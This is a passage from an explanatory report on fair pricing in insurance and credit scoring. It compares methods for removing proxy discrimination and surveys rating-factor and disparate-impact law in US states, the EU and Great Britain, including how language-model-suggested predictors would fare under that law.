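A more drastic method adjusts the prices afterwards so that they have the same distribution in every group. A customer whose price is higher than 70 percent of the prices in their own group gets the price at the 70th percentile of the common distribution. But the insurer must use each customer's group to set the price, so two people who differ only in their group can pay different amounts. Lindholm and colleagues point out that this is direct discrimination. An insurer can avoid it by averaging the adjusted prices over customers with the same predictors.

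Côté and colleagues compared these options on the Québec data. The table gives the distance between the distributions for people with low and high credit scores, where zero means the distributions are identical. A loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so a large distance in that column means one group is subsidizing the other.

| Price | Distance in loss ratios | Distance in premiums (Canadian dollars) |
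|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using credit score | 0.039 | 116.9 |
| Unaware | 0.282 | 62.7 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.343 | 49.9 |
| Adjusted afterwards, then averaged | 0.392 | 49.8 |
| Adjusted afterwards, using credit score | 0.604 | 0.9 |

Replacing the unaware price with the discrimination-free price reduced the distance in premiums and increased the distance in loss ratios, each by about a fifth. Adjusting the prices with credit score almost equalized premiums but produced by far the largest subsidies. The averaged version had larger subsidies than the discrimination-free price and brought premiums no closer together, so it offered little advantage here.

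Côté and colleagues suggest that a public scheme could pay for discounts to the disadvantaged group so that other customers would not have to. This would move the cost to taxpayers.

### Searching for a different set of predictors

Several sets of predictors may be about equally accurate but affect protected groups differently. US lenders use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for a model with similar accuracy and a smaller disparity. To look for one, a firm decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, fits models with many different sets of predictors, and chooses the model with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. It should then test that model on records not used in the search, because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is.

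Such alternatives can sacrifice little accuracy where predictors overlap, as the three geographic ones do in the French motor data. But the nine fields in those data include neither race nor sex, so nobody can use them to find out which choice would reduce a racial or gender disparity. A computer can try all 511 possible sets of nine predictors, but forty predictors allow more than a trillion sets, so a firm would have to search selectively.

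A search may not find a set of predictors with a smaller disparity and acceptable performance. Sharma notes an argument that lenders need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet their business objective, for example because it predicts default less accurately. Whether a firm adopts an alternative then depends largely on how much accuracy it says it can lose, so it should set that limit before it sees the results.

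A language model could suggest sets of predictors for the firm to test, including some that the firm does not yet collect, such as annual mileage in place of occupation. Using a language model to correct the score is less promising. Research in 2026 found that mitigation based on language models was generally less effective than conventional methods, which fits the uneven results of the prompts described earlier.

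## What insurance law allows as a rating factor

Insurance law mostly regulates which rating factors an insurer may use and what evidence must support them, so a factor faces the same rules whether a language model or an actuary proposes it. Most US states judge a factor by whether it reflects differences in cost. For car insurance, California permits only factors on an official list, while Colorado, the European Union and the UK also consider the effect on protected groups.

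### Excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory

US states regulate insurance prices, and most prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under Tennessee's statute (Pocket Law, *Section 56-5-103*), a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit or includes unreasonably high expenses. It is inadequate only if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses and would also substantially weaken competition or tend to create a monopoly.

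Unfair discrimination exists if, after allowing for practical limitations, price differences between customers fail to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses equitably. Two model laws from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, contain this definition (NAIC, 2021). Rhode Island's version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds that rates need only reflect the differences with reasonable accuracy.

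This definition depends on expected costs, not on membership in a protected group. It is fair to charge someone 50 percent more if their expected costs are 50 percent higher, but unfair to charge two people different prices if their expected costs are the same, even if neither belongs to a protected group. In the example where every customer has an expected cost of 150, the language model's surcharge of 60 for area Z would be unfair discrimination, and showing this would not require data on group membership.

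The standard can, however, allow proxy effects. In the original area example, the unaware price meets the standard because it is 100 higher in Z, where customers cost 100 more on average. The discrimination-free price is only 40 higher in Z, so a regulator who compared prices with average costs in each area could object that the difference is too small. An insurer that wants to remove a proxy effect voluntarily may therefore have to persuade its regulator first.

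### What an insurer files

Some states must approve a rate before the insurer uses it, some only require the insurer to file it, and some require no filing. In November 2026, Missouri proposed requiring actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028, according to *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026).

Where regulators review a rating plan, the insurer typically files its factors, the multiplier for each category, and the loss data behind them. A draft of NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a guide for state reviewers, recommends checking how the insurer built the model, how it handled missing values and outliers, and whether each input relates to expected losses or expenses. It also recommends checking how much individual premiums would change and whether the insurer could explain the changes to customers.

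The guide warns that a GLM effectively treats its data as fully credible, however few records there are, and that insurers with a lot of data may pick predictors whose correlation with losses is spurious. It therefore recommends that a complete filing include evidence validating the whole rating plan and not just the statistical model. It also notes that insurers often give too little support for the weights in scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic. The weights in a tariff would also have too little support if they came from a language model.

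If an insurer uses a language model to shortlist predictors and then fits an ordinary GLM, the filing may look like any other GLM filing and show none of the rejected fields. NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) covers the lasso and similar methods. A reviewer who sees a lasso with unequal penalties should ask where they came from, because LLM-Lasso gets them from a language model.

### Correlation or cause

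Regulators and insurers have argued over whether a statistical link is enough to justify a rating factor. Under an earlier draft of the NAIC guide, reviewers were to ask modellers to document a basic causal understanding of each variable, not just a correlation. R Street (2019), a free-market think tank, objected that this requirement went well beyond ASOP No. 12, the US actuarial standard on classifying risks. The insurers' trade association NAMIC argued in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that rating laws contain no such test and that regulators cannot create one through a white paper.

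Under the best practices that NAIC (2025) reprints in a draft manual, a rating factor need only be "related to" differences in expected loss or expense. A real correlation can meet that standard if the state does not prohibit the factor.

A causal test would rule out some proxies, such as shopping at a men's clothing store, that predict claims only because they reveal group membership. But a language model can produce a causal explanation for almost anything, as GPT-4o did for the randomly named genes. If regulators ask for causal explanations, they will need evidence that the explanations are true, such as data showing that a group drives more at night.

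### Fairness by cost and fairness by group

Cost-based fairness means that people should pay for the risk they bring. Group-based fairness means that a protected group should not carry a heavier burden without a good reason. In its strictest form, it means that groups should pay the same.

Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, give a precise version of the first idea. For every price p and every group s,

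average claims of customers who pay p and belong to s = p.

In other words, customers who pay the same price should cost the same on average, whichever group they belong to. The unaware price fails this test in the area example. Everyone in Z pays 220, but members of group A there cost 240 and the others cost 140. The discrimination-free price also fails, because both groups pay 190 in Z. Only prices that depend on group membership would pass, with group A paying 240 in Z and 200 elsewhere, and the others paying 140 in Z and 100 elsewhere.

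This is why Denuit and colleagues recommend the test only for attributes that an insurer may lawfully use in its prices. They also cite a proof that the strict versions of the two ideas conflict when average claims differ between groups, because no set of prices can then both match costs within every group and have the same distribution in every group. Better modelling cannot resolve this conflict, so lawmakers have to decide which idea takes priority for each attribute.

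The NAIC's reviews lean towards the cost-based idea of fairness. Its staff help states assess insurers' models, but the draft manual excludes any separate analysis of correlation with unlawful characteristics or of disparate impact. State legislators have moved a little towards the group-based idea. The *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), treats proxy discrimination as unfair discrimination in every kind of insurance. But NCOIL's first definition of the term, in 2021, covered only the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for a protected one, so it would not apply to an insurer that innocently accepted a language model's suggestion.

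### Bans on particular factors

In addition to the cost standard, many states ban the use of particular attributes. Kiplinger's *A California Court Just Upheld Higher Insurance Rates for Single Drivers* reports that Massachusetts, Michigan, Hawaii and California ban the use of credit scores in car insurance rates. It also reports that New York bans occupation and education, and that Michigan bans factors such as gender and education.

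A ban on a named factor is easy to understand and check. It is also easy to put in a prompt as a list of forbidden columns, the instruction that worked best in Bui and colleagues' study. But it allows every factor it doesn't name, including proxies for the banned one.

California instead lists the factors that car insurers may use. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, premiums must depend on the following factors in decreasing order of importance:

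1. The driver's safety record.
2. The number of miles driven each year.
3. Years of driving experience.
4. Other factors that the insurance commissioner adopts by regulation and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss.

The *California Insurance Code* treats the use of any unapproved criterion as unfair discrimination, so a factor can predict claims perfectly and still be unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that wants to change a rate has to prove that the change is justified.

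The California Code of Regulations' *Use of Rating Factors* also bars factors based on race, language, colour, religion, national origin, ancestry, age, political affiliation or sexual orientation. Yet insurers must use years of driving experience, which is a close proxy for age. Lawmakers evidently accepted that proxy because experience is itself relevant to risk.

California also controls how much weight an optional factor can get. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 10 § 2632.7*, insurers analyse the three mandatory factors first and remove the variation in losses that these explain before analysing the optional factors. Suppose unmarried drivers cost 21 percent more than married ones, and the mandatory factors account for a 10 percent difference. The multiplier left for marital status is 1.21/1.10 = 1.10. An optional factor's weight therefore cannot reflect the effect of mileage, as occupation's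 weight did in an earlier example, but it can still reflect the effect of race or sex, because neither is in the sequence.

Occupation can also affect California prices through group plans. Insurers may sell these plans to people in one occupation, and the code does not treat group rates as unfairly discriminatory if the insurer averages them broadly across the group. A survey reported in Insurance Journal's *California Proposes Major Change on Auto Insurance Group Discounts* (2019) found that a quarter of Californians received such discounts, ranging from 1.5 to 25.9 percent. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog points out that the state has never adopted occupation as a rating factor and regards the discounts as a way around the list of permitted factors. Regulators began to restrict the discounts in 2015 but withdrew after consumers and legislators objected, according to the Assembly Insurance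 Committee's *The Uncertain Future of Auto and Home Group Insurance*. Regulators published new draft rules in 2019.

### Marital status in California

California has allowed marital status as an optional rating factor since 1996. In 2005 the legislature added it to the characteristics protected by the Unruh Act, the state's main civil rights law for businesses. Unmarried drivers later sued, alleging that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers because of the factor.

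The plaintiffs lost in the California Court of Appeal in July 2026 (*Ison v. Lara*, 2026). The majority relied on a clause in the Unruh Act that says the Act gives no right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and counted the 1996 regulation as such a law. The plaintiffs had not disputed that marital status has a substantial relationship to losses, so the case was about which law prevailed, not about statistics. The dissenting judge argued that the 2005 amendment also changed the insurance statutes on which the regulation rests (Rosanes, 2026, *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California*).

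Two months later, Ricardo Lara, the commissioner who had defended the regulation, proposed to end it. Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) quotes his view that rates should reflect actual driving risk, not personal circumstances. The proposal is dated 16 September, and none of the releases listed up to mid-November in the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) announces a final rule.

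Lara's reasoning amounts to a causal test. Marital status predicts losses, but getting married presumably does little by itself to make someone a better driver. California took a similar approach to gender, and a rule that took effect in 2019 required insurers to remove it from their car insurance plans.

In 1990 a Los Angeles judge threw out a commissioner's rules that would have stopped insurers from using ZIP code, age, gender and marital status, even though these factors predict losses. The judge ruled that car insurance prices must be based on cost (Los Angeles Times, *Insurance Rules Would Hike Cost for Most Drivers*). Consumer Watchdog (2025) takes the opposite view of Proposition 103, arguing that the law deliberately puts fairness and civil rights above actuarial considerations.

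### Colorado's SB 21-169

Colorado passed SB 21-169 in 2021. The law covers race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression. It applies to external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, education and occupation, and to models that use such data. Their use is unfair discrimination if all of these conditions hold:

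- The data or model correlates with a protected characteristic.
- Its use has a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group.
- That outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

The definition does not require intent. It combines the two ideas of fairness by starting from the burden on the group and then allowing a defence based on cost.

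It clearly covers the unsupported surcharge for Z, if area counts as external data, because group A would pay 36 more on average than everyone else while costing the same. The original area example is harder to judge. Under the unaware price, group A pays 60 more on average, but its members cost 124 more, so an insurer could argue that the difference in losses more than justifies the difference in price. A critic could reply that living in Z adds only 40 to anyone's cost and that the rest of the surcharge comes from group membership. The phrase "reasonable correlation" doesn't specify which comparison to use.

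Colorado's ban on discriminatory uses of external data depends on rules that the state's insurance commissioner adopts for each type of insurance. The first rule, on how insurers govern their data and models, has applied to life insurers since November 2023. An amendment extended it to private passenger car insurance and health benefit plans from October 2025, but not to home insurance. Colorado has been slower to settle how insurers must test for unfair outcomes, and Huang and Hooker's 2026 study still describes the testing rule for life insurance as a draft.

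### The European Union after Test-Achats

EU law used to let member states permit different premiums for men and women if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The European Court of Justice struck down that provision in the 2011 Test-Achats case, with effect from 21 December 2012. Since then, insurers have had to offer unisex premiums and benefits in new contracts, even where sex predicts costs.

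Despite the ban, the European Commission's guidance on the judgment permits factors correlated with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. Insurers may charge more for powerful engines, for example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Denuit and colleagues explain that an insurer may not use a feature that is correlated with sex but has no effect on claims.

The guidance works for factors that are purely true risk factors or purely proxies, but many are a mix of both. In the area example, if the groups were men and women, area would be a true risk factor because living in Z adds 40 to anyone's cost. But the unaware price is 100 higher there, and the guidance does not say whether the insurer must remove the other 60. The underlying directive also prohibits indirect discrimination unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary,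 so a customer has grounds to challenge the extra 60.

EU insurers can investigate this if they record customers' sex. Denuit and colleagues distinguish the commercial premium, which may not depend on sex, from the technical premium, an internal estimate of cost that generally does depend on it.

### Indirect discrimination in Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010 covers insurance as a service in England, Wales and Scotland. It generally prohibits different premiums for men and women in contracts made since the end of 2012. Section 19 also prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an insurer's rule applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The insurer has a defence if it can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

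Pricing according to risk is very likely a legitimate aim, so most disputes would be about whether using the factor is proportionate. The insurer would need evidence that the factor predicts claims, and would have to explain why a less harmful factor would not do. The US cost standard does not require that explanation. Since January 2024 the Act has also protected people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer the same disadvantage, such as the customers in Z who do not belong to group A.

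The Act lets an insurer treat disabled customers differently if it acts reasonably and relies on relevant information from a source it is reasonable to rely on. A similar condition applies to risk assessments that use age. These conditions are a useful test of whether an insurer can rely on a language model's general knowledge, although they weren't written for that purpose. An answer without references would have difficulty passing, because the models' stated uncertainty was so unreliable in Zou and Liu's study.

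These laws treat marital status very differently. The Act's rules on services do not cover marriage and civil partnership, so British insurers may generally use marital status as a rating factor, while California proposes to end its use.

### Arguments over restricting predictive factors

The main argument against restrictions is the subsidy objection described earlier. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are unmarried and pay $80 more than the married half. If the insurer stops using marital status and keeps its income unchanged, each unmarried customer saves $40 and each married customer pays $40 more. Married customers would reasonably ask why they should pay more when they cost less to insure on average.

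Insurers also argue that good prediction makes cover easier to get, because they can charge a high-risk driver a suitable price instead of refusing cover. R Street attributes the small size of residual markets, which cover drivers whom ordinary insurers reject, to credit-based insurance scores. In 2019 these markets held more than 1 percent of car policies in only four states (Maryland, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and North Carolina). California and Hawaii, which ban credit scores, were not among them, so a state can have a small residual market without credit scoring, though scoring may help elsewhere.

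The dispute over credit scores is partly about whether they act as proxies for race and ethnicity. In its 2007 study of car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission found that the scores predicted claims and that only a small part of their effect came from acting as such proxies. But Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, so they would still pay more. The finding largely settles the dispute for someone who cares only whether premiums match expected costs, but not for someone concerned about the burden on groups.

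Supporters of restrictions argue that premiums should depend on things people can control. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, makes this argument in an article reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, citing safety records and mileage. Pricing by mileage also rewards people for driving less, whereas using marital status does not encourage any behavior that matters to insurers. But Proposition 103 does not fully follow this principle, because it also uses years of driving experience, which new drivers cannot increase through effort.

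A closed list of rating factors gives the best protection against hidden proxies, because a new factor needs public approval before it can affect premiums. That requirement also delays useful factors. Restricting a factor seems most justified when a more direct measure of risk exists, because the insurer then loses little accuracy. For many jobs, mileage is a more direct measure than occupation.

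### A language model proposes occupation

Suppose a language model advises a motor insurer to charge construction workers 15 percent more than other drivers, because they start early, carry heavy tools and travel between sites. Most construction workers are men, so the surcharge would fall mainly on men.

The model's general knowledge is a good reason to test occupation but weak support for basing premiums on it. Industry tables are outside information too, but a reviewer can ask how many claims a table contains and which years and places they come from. The language model's 15 percent figure has no such details behind it. If the model cites a published study, the insurer can verify and file that study, which then provides the support instead of the model.

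A language model's suggestion has one statistical advantage. An insurer that searches thousands of columns will find some that correlate with claims by chance. If the model suggests occupation before anyone looks at the claims, the insurer can use its records to test that one factor fairly. The insurer loses this advantage if it tests 40 suggested factors and files only the ones that pass.

The test needs a fair amount of data. If the insurer has plenty of other customers, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of claims by construction workers:

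95% interval ≈ estimated multiplier × e^(±1.96/√claims).

| Claims by construction workers | Estimated multiplier | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.15 | 0.87 to 1.52 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 | Supports a surcharge |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.10 | Contradicts the 15 percent |

At 10 claims per 100 years of cover, 400 claims require about 4,000 years of cover for construction workers alone. An insurer with only 50 claims might combine them with the model's prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale and the records show no effect, the fitted surcharge will still be about 10 percent. The insurer should therefore file the estimate based only on its data alongside any combined estimate.

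The estimates should also allow for mileage and the other accepted factors. The table below shows how each set of rules would probably apply if the estimates do this.

| Place | No data yet | Data confirm the surcharge | Data contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state with only the cost standard | Weak support | Probably lawful | Unfairly discriminatory |
| New York, as Kiplinger describes it | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
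| California | Prohibited as a rating factor | Prohibited unless the commissioner adds occupation to the list | Prohibited |
| Colorado | No evidence that losses justify the burden on men | Lawful unless the burden exceeds what losses reasonably support | Unlawful if men bear a disproportionate burden |
| European Union | No evidence that occupation is a true risk factor | Lawful if occupation matters apart from sex | Unlawful, because the factor tracks sex but not claims |
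| Great Britain | Hard to justify | Probably justified, unless a less harmful factor would do | Not justified |

In California, confirming data would only help the insurer argue for changing the regulations. In the EU, the insurer should rerun the regression with sex included. If the multiplier for construction workers falls from 1.15 to 1.03, most of the surcharge was a charge for being male. Occupation would still have a small effect of its own, and the insurer could defend a multiplier of 1.03 much more easily than one of 1.15.

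Claims data can also stop supporting a factor after it has been approved. California's code bars an unfairly discriminatory rate from being approved or remaining in effect. If construction workers' claims become similar to everyone else's, the insurer cannot rely on an old filing to keep the surcharge. Asking the language model again would not help, since it would probably give the same answer.

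## Disparate-impact law in lending and other scoring

The main limits on the predictors US lenders use come from anti-discrimination law. Lenders do not usually file their scoring factors with a regulator, as many insurers must. The law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, such as by giving extra points to white applicants. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. A lender that takes points off for living in certain districts may cause a disparate impact, even if nobody at the firm thought about race.

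The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact matters for predictors chosen by a language model, because the analyst who accepts them seldom intends to discriminate. Since July 2026, the federal regulator has taken the position that the main credit discrimination law covers only disparate treatment. Two pending lawsuits challenge that position.

### Griggs and Inclusive Communities

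The doctrine of disparate impact comes from an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs in North Carolina, where 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bars requirements that exclude Black workers and have no demonstrated link to job performance.

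The company had never studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted good work. An executive testified that the company adopted the requirements because it thought they would improve its workforce. Similarly, a language model's prior may be sensible in general, but nobody has tested it on the firm's own records.

In *Texas v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing, holding by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A non-profit group had argued that a Texas agency gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court limited such claims by requiring the plaintiff to show both a statistical gap and a specific policy that causes it, and by giving the defendant room to explain the interest that the policy serves. The non-profit lost when the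 case went back to the trial court, largely because it had not identified such a policy.

### The three stages of a claim

Until 2026 the official commentary on lending rules described the test in one sentence, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reproduces. (NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs in one of the two lawsuits.) A claim has three stages:

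1. The applicant shows that an identified practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would reasonably meet that need as well.

In an invented example, a mortgage lender asks a language model to choose five predictors for a risk score, and the model includes a risk index for the applicant's district. The lender fits the weights to its own loans. Half of the applicants are Black and half are white, and the lender approves the 70 percent with the best scores. An outside expert then refits the score twice, once without the district index and once with the debt-to-income ratio in its place.

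| Predictors | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap | Accuracy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's five | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 0.742 |
| Without the district index | 66% | 74% | 8 points | 0.731 |
| Debt-to-income ratio instead | 65% | 75% | 10 points | 0.742 |

Applicants would do better to challenge the district index or the finished score than the use of a language model, because consulting a model does not by itself burden anyone. Here, removing the index and refitting the score reduces the gap from 20 to 8 points, which is good evidence that using the index causes much of the gap. In a more complex score, the effect of one predictor may depend on all the others. Title VII lets plaintiffs treat a decision process as a single practice if they show that its elements cannot be separated, and the old lending commentary borrowed Title VII's burdens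 of proof. An applicant could therefore argue that a score built from boosted trees or embeddings is a single practice.

Predicting default is clearly a legitimate business need. The lender has a reasonable defence if its records show that the district index improves the prediction, but the defence should fail if they show that the index predicts nothing, because the index then does not serve that need.

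The difficult case is a new lender with too few loans to test the model's suggestion. It could argue that the suggestion reflects common knowledge about credit, and a court might give some weight to that business judgement. But *Griggs* is a bad precedent for the lender, since the power company also relied on a plausible judgement. The federal lending commentary, though not written for disparate-impact claims, lets a lender use a scoring system built on other lenders' data but requires it to validate the system on its own data when those become available (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). A lender could do the same with a language model's suggestion, though the suggestion is weaker evidence than pooled loan records.

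Proxies that predict default are harder to challenge at this stage. If the district index improves accuracy only because it reveals race, the lender can still cite the improvement in its defense. The applicant would have to argue that inferring race is not a legitimate way to predict default, or find a less discriminatory alternative.

Replacing the index with the debt-to-income ratio gives the same accuracy and half the gap, so it should defeat the lender's defence under the old test. Only dropping the index would be a weaker alternative, because accuracy falls by 0.011 and the lender could say that its need is no longer met "as well". The lender could also dispute whether the original and replacement scores are equally accurate, even though both measure 0.742. On 20,000 test loans with 1,000 defaults, each figure has a standard error of about 0.009. The error in the difference is smaller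 because both scores are tested on the same loans, but the lender could still argue that they differ in profit, or in accuracy near the cut-off.

The law is unclear about how hard a lender must look for an alternative. Under Title VII, an employer is liable at this stage only if it refuses to adopt one, so a lender could reply that nobody had offered it a better set of predictors. That reply is less convincing when a language model chose the predictors, because running the same prompt again often produces a different list. One of those lists may be as accurate with a smaller gap, and it could already be in the lender's logs.

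### When the model selects race or sex

In Bui and colleagues' study of generated code, language models included sensitive attributes such as race and sex in most of the programs they wrote. If a lender uses a program that scores applicants differently by race, this is disparate treatment, even if the analyst wanted only accuracy.

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). A city department made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct and the department was trying to cover its costs, but the Court found that the department had unlawfully treated individual women differently because of their sex. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), another employment case, the Court said that a harmless motive does not make an openly discriminatory policy neutral.

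Under the commentary on lending rules that the CFPB reissued in 2026, a credit scoring system may not use any prohibited basis except age as a variable, even if software selected the variable. Lenders also generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, so many loan datasets lack those columns. Mortgage data are an exception, because federal rules require many lenders to collect both for monitoring.

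A lender might say that it never read the code and did not know that it used race. This could affect the damages, but it seems a poor defence to the claim itself, because the lender chose to use the score and could have quickly listed its inputs.

A separate rule lets a lender use age as a predictor if the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count old age against the applicant. Any other system is "judgmental", and a lender using one may consider age only to determine a relevant element of creditworthiness. A score whose weights come from a language model is probably judgmental, because the weights are derived from text rather than lending records. A weight on age that would be lawful in a score fitted to lending records could then be unlawful if a language model supplied it.

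How the law applies is less clear when a language model judges applicants directly. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, changing only the race label on an application changed the recommended interest rate. An applicant could call this disparate treatment, because the same person would have got a better rate with a different label. The lender could answer that it gave no such instruction and that no person intended the difference. That answer is much weaker if the lender keeps using the model after seeing the difference in a paired test.

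The new commentary prohibits neutral criteria only where they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people based on protected characteristics. A district index that a language model suggested and an analyst innocently accepted falls outside this wording. Even knowing about a proxy's effect may not amount to intent. In a 1979 constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply that standard here, a lender that learns from an audit that the index reveals race, and keeps it for its accuracy, has probably not committed disparate treatment.

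### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Since 1976 the prohibited grounds have included race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011.

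From 1977, Regulation B said that Congress had intended an "effects test" (liability for disparate impact) to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It finalized them as proposed in a rule published on 22 April 2026. Since the rule took effect on 21 July, Regulation B has said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

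The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims, it has usually pointed to statutory language about the effects of an action. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other protected traits, and has no similar phrase about effects.

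The agency gives several further reasons:

- The old rule relied only on committee reports, which Congress never enacted.
- Only two federal appeals courts had found that ECOA covers disparate impact, with little analysis of the text, and two more had assumed it without deciding.
- Fear of liability may push lenders to adjust their policies by race, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
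- Liability may burden AI developers and users, and so hold back models that could extend credit to more people.

The challengers reply that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects, because the Court used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe what Title VII prohibits. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the Senate report on the 1976 Act cites *Griggs*, that eight federal agencies accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1994, and that bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The complaint also argues that automated models make the doctrine more necessary, because a modeller's choice of data can "bake in" earlier discrimination.

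The phrase from *Griggs* is not strong evidence because, as the CFPB points out, the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" in that case without any apparent distinction. The challengers have a better argument in the Fair Housing Act's section on lending, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any person" in home loans because of race. That section has no language about effects either, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact.

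The CFPB answers that this section appears alongside other provisions that imply liability for effects, such as an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. ECOA has no such provisions. But the agency concedes that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it wrote the section, and that the Supreme Court explained this part of its ruling only briefly. A court could reasonably rule either way.

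In its reply on AI, the agency says that people will remain protected because neutral policies are still illegal when they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. This protects applicants against a lender that hides its intentions, but not against a predictor that entered the score because a language model suggested it.

The rule also leaves lenders unsure how much they may test. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race from names and addresses to check for disparities. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it didn't forbid the practice. Still, a lender that changes its predictors because of their racial effects might now face a claim that it acted on the basis of race. This risk seems greatest if the lender gives up accuracy to reduce a racial disparity, and smallest if it drops a predictor that its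 own data do not support.

### The lawsuits and the FTC

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two fair-lending consultancies sued the CFPB in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026, asking the court to cancel the rule. They argue that it conflicts with the Act, that the agency did not justify the change properly, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

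A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, so two courts could reach different conclusions about the same rule. The plaintiffs in the second suit are the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares responsibility for enforcing ECOA against lenders that are not banks. It has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported on 7 August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

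### What applicants can still use

Neither agency can change a statute, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue under ECOA for disparate impact, but NCLC notes that the applicant would have to persuade the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. ECOA also protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could probably use this defence for decisions made since 21 July 2026, but not for earlier ones.

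The Fair Housing Act is a firmer basis for claims. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but agencies cannot overturn the holding in *Inclusive Communities*. The Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, but not ordinary car loans or credit cards. Its list of protected attributes leaves out age and marital status.

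For those loans, applicants depend mostly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and says New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the combination of state and federal rules a compliance minefield for banks. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), a piece of legal advice for lenders, warns them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether.

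The table shows where a federal disparate-impact claim was available in December 2026.

| What the score decides | Federal disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|
| Mortgages and other home loans | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Car loans, credit cards, business loans | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA |
| Hiring and promotion | Yes, under Title VII |
| Homeowners' insurance | In some courts, depending on state insurance law |
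| Car insurance | None under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act |
| Benefits from federally funded programmes | No private claim based on race under Title VI, the main statute |

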